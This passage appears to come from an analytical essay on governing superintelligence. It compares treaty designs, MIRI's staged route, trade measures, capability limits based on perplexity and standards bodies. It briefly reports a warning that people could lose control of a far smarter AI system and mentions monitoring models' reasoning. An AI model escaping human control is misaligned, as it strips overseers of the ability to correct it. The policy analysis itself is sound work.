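The test-ban treaty has been of some use even though it has never taken effect. Its monitoring network operates, and most countries behave as if the treaty were in force. The only confirmed nuclear explosions between 1999 and 2025 were North Korea's. But countries can stop testing and still keep the weapons they have. They may fear losing everything to a rival if they hold off building superintelligence, so an AI treaty that never took effect would probably restrain them much less.

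A ban on superintelligence would do better with a short list of countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. The list has to include the US and China, since a ban without either would leave a leading developer unrestricted. Other countries' ratifications could be weighted by their share of the world's AI chips, as the Montreal Protocol weighted them by consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. A threshold based on share alone wouldn't be enough, because American companies own so much of the world's AI hardware that a two-thirds rule might be met without China.

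A treaty that takes effect only once everyone has joined also has drawbacks. If a partial ban would lower the risk by 5 points, contrary to what the example assumes, such a treaty gives up a gain of 1 point. Somebody could also build superintelligence before it takes effect.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively suggest starting with American rules and then trying to extend them abroad. They think domestic limits would slow China too, since its companies would have less to copy. They propose slowing development, not banning it, and they wrote their proposals in about a week. A complete American halt would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy, but it would give rivals more time to overtake the United States.

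A possible compromise is a national law that starts at once and expires unless the rival country joins the ban. If the US has a six-month lead over China, a three-month law that China doesn't join would reduce that lead by at most half. China would see that the US was willing to stop, and would have a deadline for responding. But China could also wait for the law to expire.

### Trade measures against outsiders

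The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 its members could not import the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. Each country that joined left the remaining non-members with fewer countries to trade these chemicals with.

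The same mechanism could help a ban grow. Suppose a government gains 3 units by staying outside the ban but would lose 5 if it were cut off from all its foreign trade in chips and AI services. It should join once the members control 60% of that trade. A few countries might reach that level together, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Scher and colleagues also propose rewards for joining, including access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

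The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect comparison because companies soon found affordable substitutes for most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and its members created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Existing AI models can replace some of what superintelligence might offer, but not the prospect of military dominance. Trade measures would therefore work best on countries that mainly want AI for their economies, and least well on China, which is building its own chip industry.

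The Protocol also let members trade with a non-member that had shown it was following the rules. An AI treaty would need a similar exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips but isn't a member of the UN.

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once. They describe one possible route to it:

1. The US and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and developing inspection tools.
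2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on making superintelligence safe and on preparing society for it.
6. Governments allow its development under continued supervision.

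Nobody has to stop before the fourth stage, so a breakdown before then wouldn't give anyone the lead. The process might still leave behind working communication channels, a better count of the world's chips and tested inspection tools. The channel for AI incidents that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

The fourth stage has phases of its own. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so inspectors would quickly be supervising most of them. Finding the smallest clusters could take up to two years, although the draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days.

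The main drawback of introducing a ban in stages is delay. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 after two years of preparation. A state that expected a ban would also have time to hide chips before inspectors arrived.

In the running example, suppose stages make a failed attempt lower the risk by 0.5 points, but the delay cuts the chance of an effective ban from 10% to 7%. The attempt then raises the total risk by 0.1 points, because the lost chance of success outweighs the benefit when the attempt fails. Stages are a better choice if governments would never have accepted the full treaty immediately, which Scher and colleagues think is the case today.

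### Pacing, capability limits and standards

Several less ambitious proposals compete with a ban for the attention of officials, donors and researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the broadest support inside the industry. 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed the July statement, including Amodei, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors.

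The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that this helped it attract so many signatures, because people could support preparation without agreeing that it was time to act. The statement also avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown". This suggests that association with a ban reduces support inside the laboratories, though campaigns for a ban may also have made the statement look moderate by comparison.

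Preparation has value even if nobody ever uses the tools to slow AI, and it would help a ban too. If better inspection cut the share of bans that somebody evades from a third to a fifth, the attempt in the running example would lower the risk by 0.5 points. But having the tools doesn't make people willing to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement, said that slowing AI would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

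OpenAI's proposal goes further. In November, Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on a capability limit and not pass it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a new method of monitoring models' reasoning. More limits would follow. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too much smarter than them (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

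The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). If Pachocki is right, a limit would need a wide safety margin.

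Perplexity also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make it much better at a task without improving its predictions of text. A company at the limit could therefore make its model far more capable without changing its perplexity score. This makes the other measurements that Pachocki proposed using alongside perplexity essential.

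An agreement among laboratories could start much sooner than a treaty, because no parliament would have to act. But it would share some weaknesses of a partial ban, since companies that didn't join could overtake those that did. It might also be illegal. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition authorities may not let rivals coordinate the pace of development.

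Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present, and proposes a new international body to set standards for AI, modelled partly on those that oversee global finance. The Basel Committee, for example, has no legal power, but it sets standards for banks that its members, including the US and China, apply through their own laws. A body without legal power is easier to create than a treaty with inspectors, but its members can apply its standards late or weakly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a narrower version, a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

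These proposals are more likely to succeed than a ban but would achieve less. Suppose governments are 40% likely to create a standards body, which would lower the risk by 1 point. Working for it then lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average, while the attempt at a ban in the running example has no expected benefit. For someone with the earlier 95% baseline, attempting a ban lowers the risk by at least 5.25 points, so a standards body would have to lower it by far more than 1 point to be the better use of the same effort.
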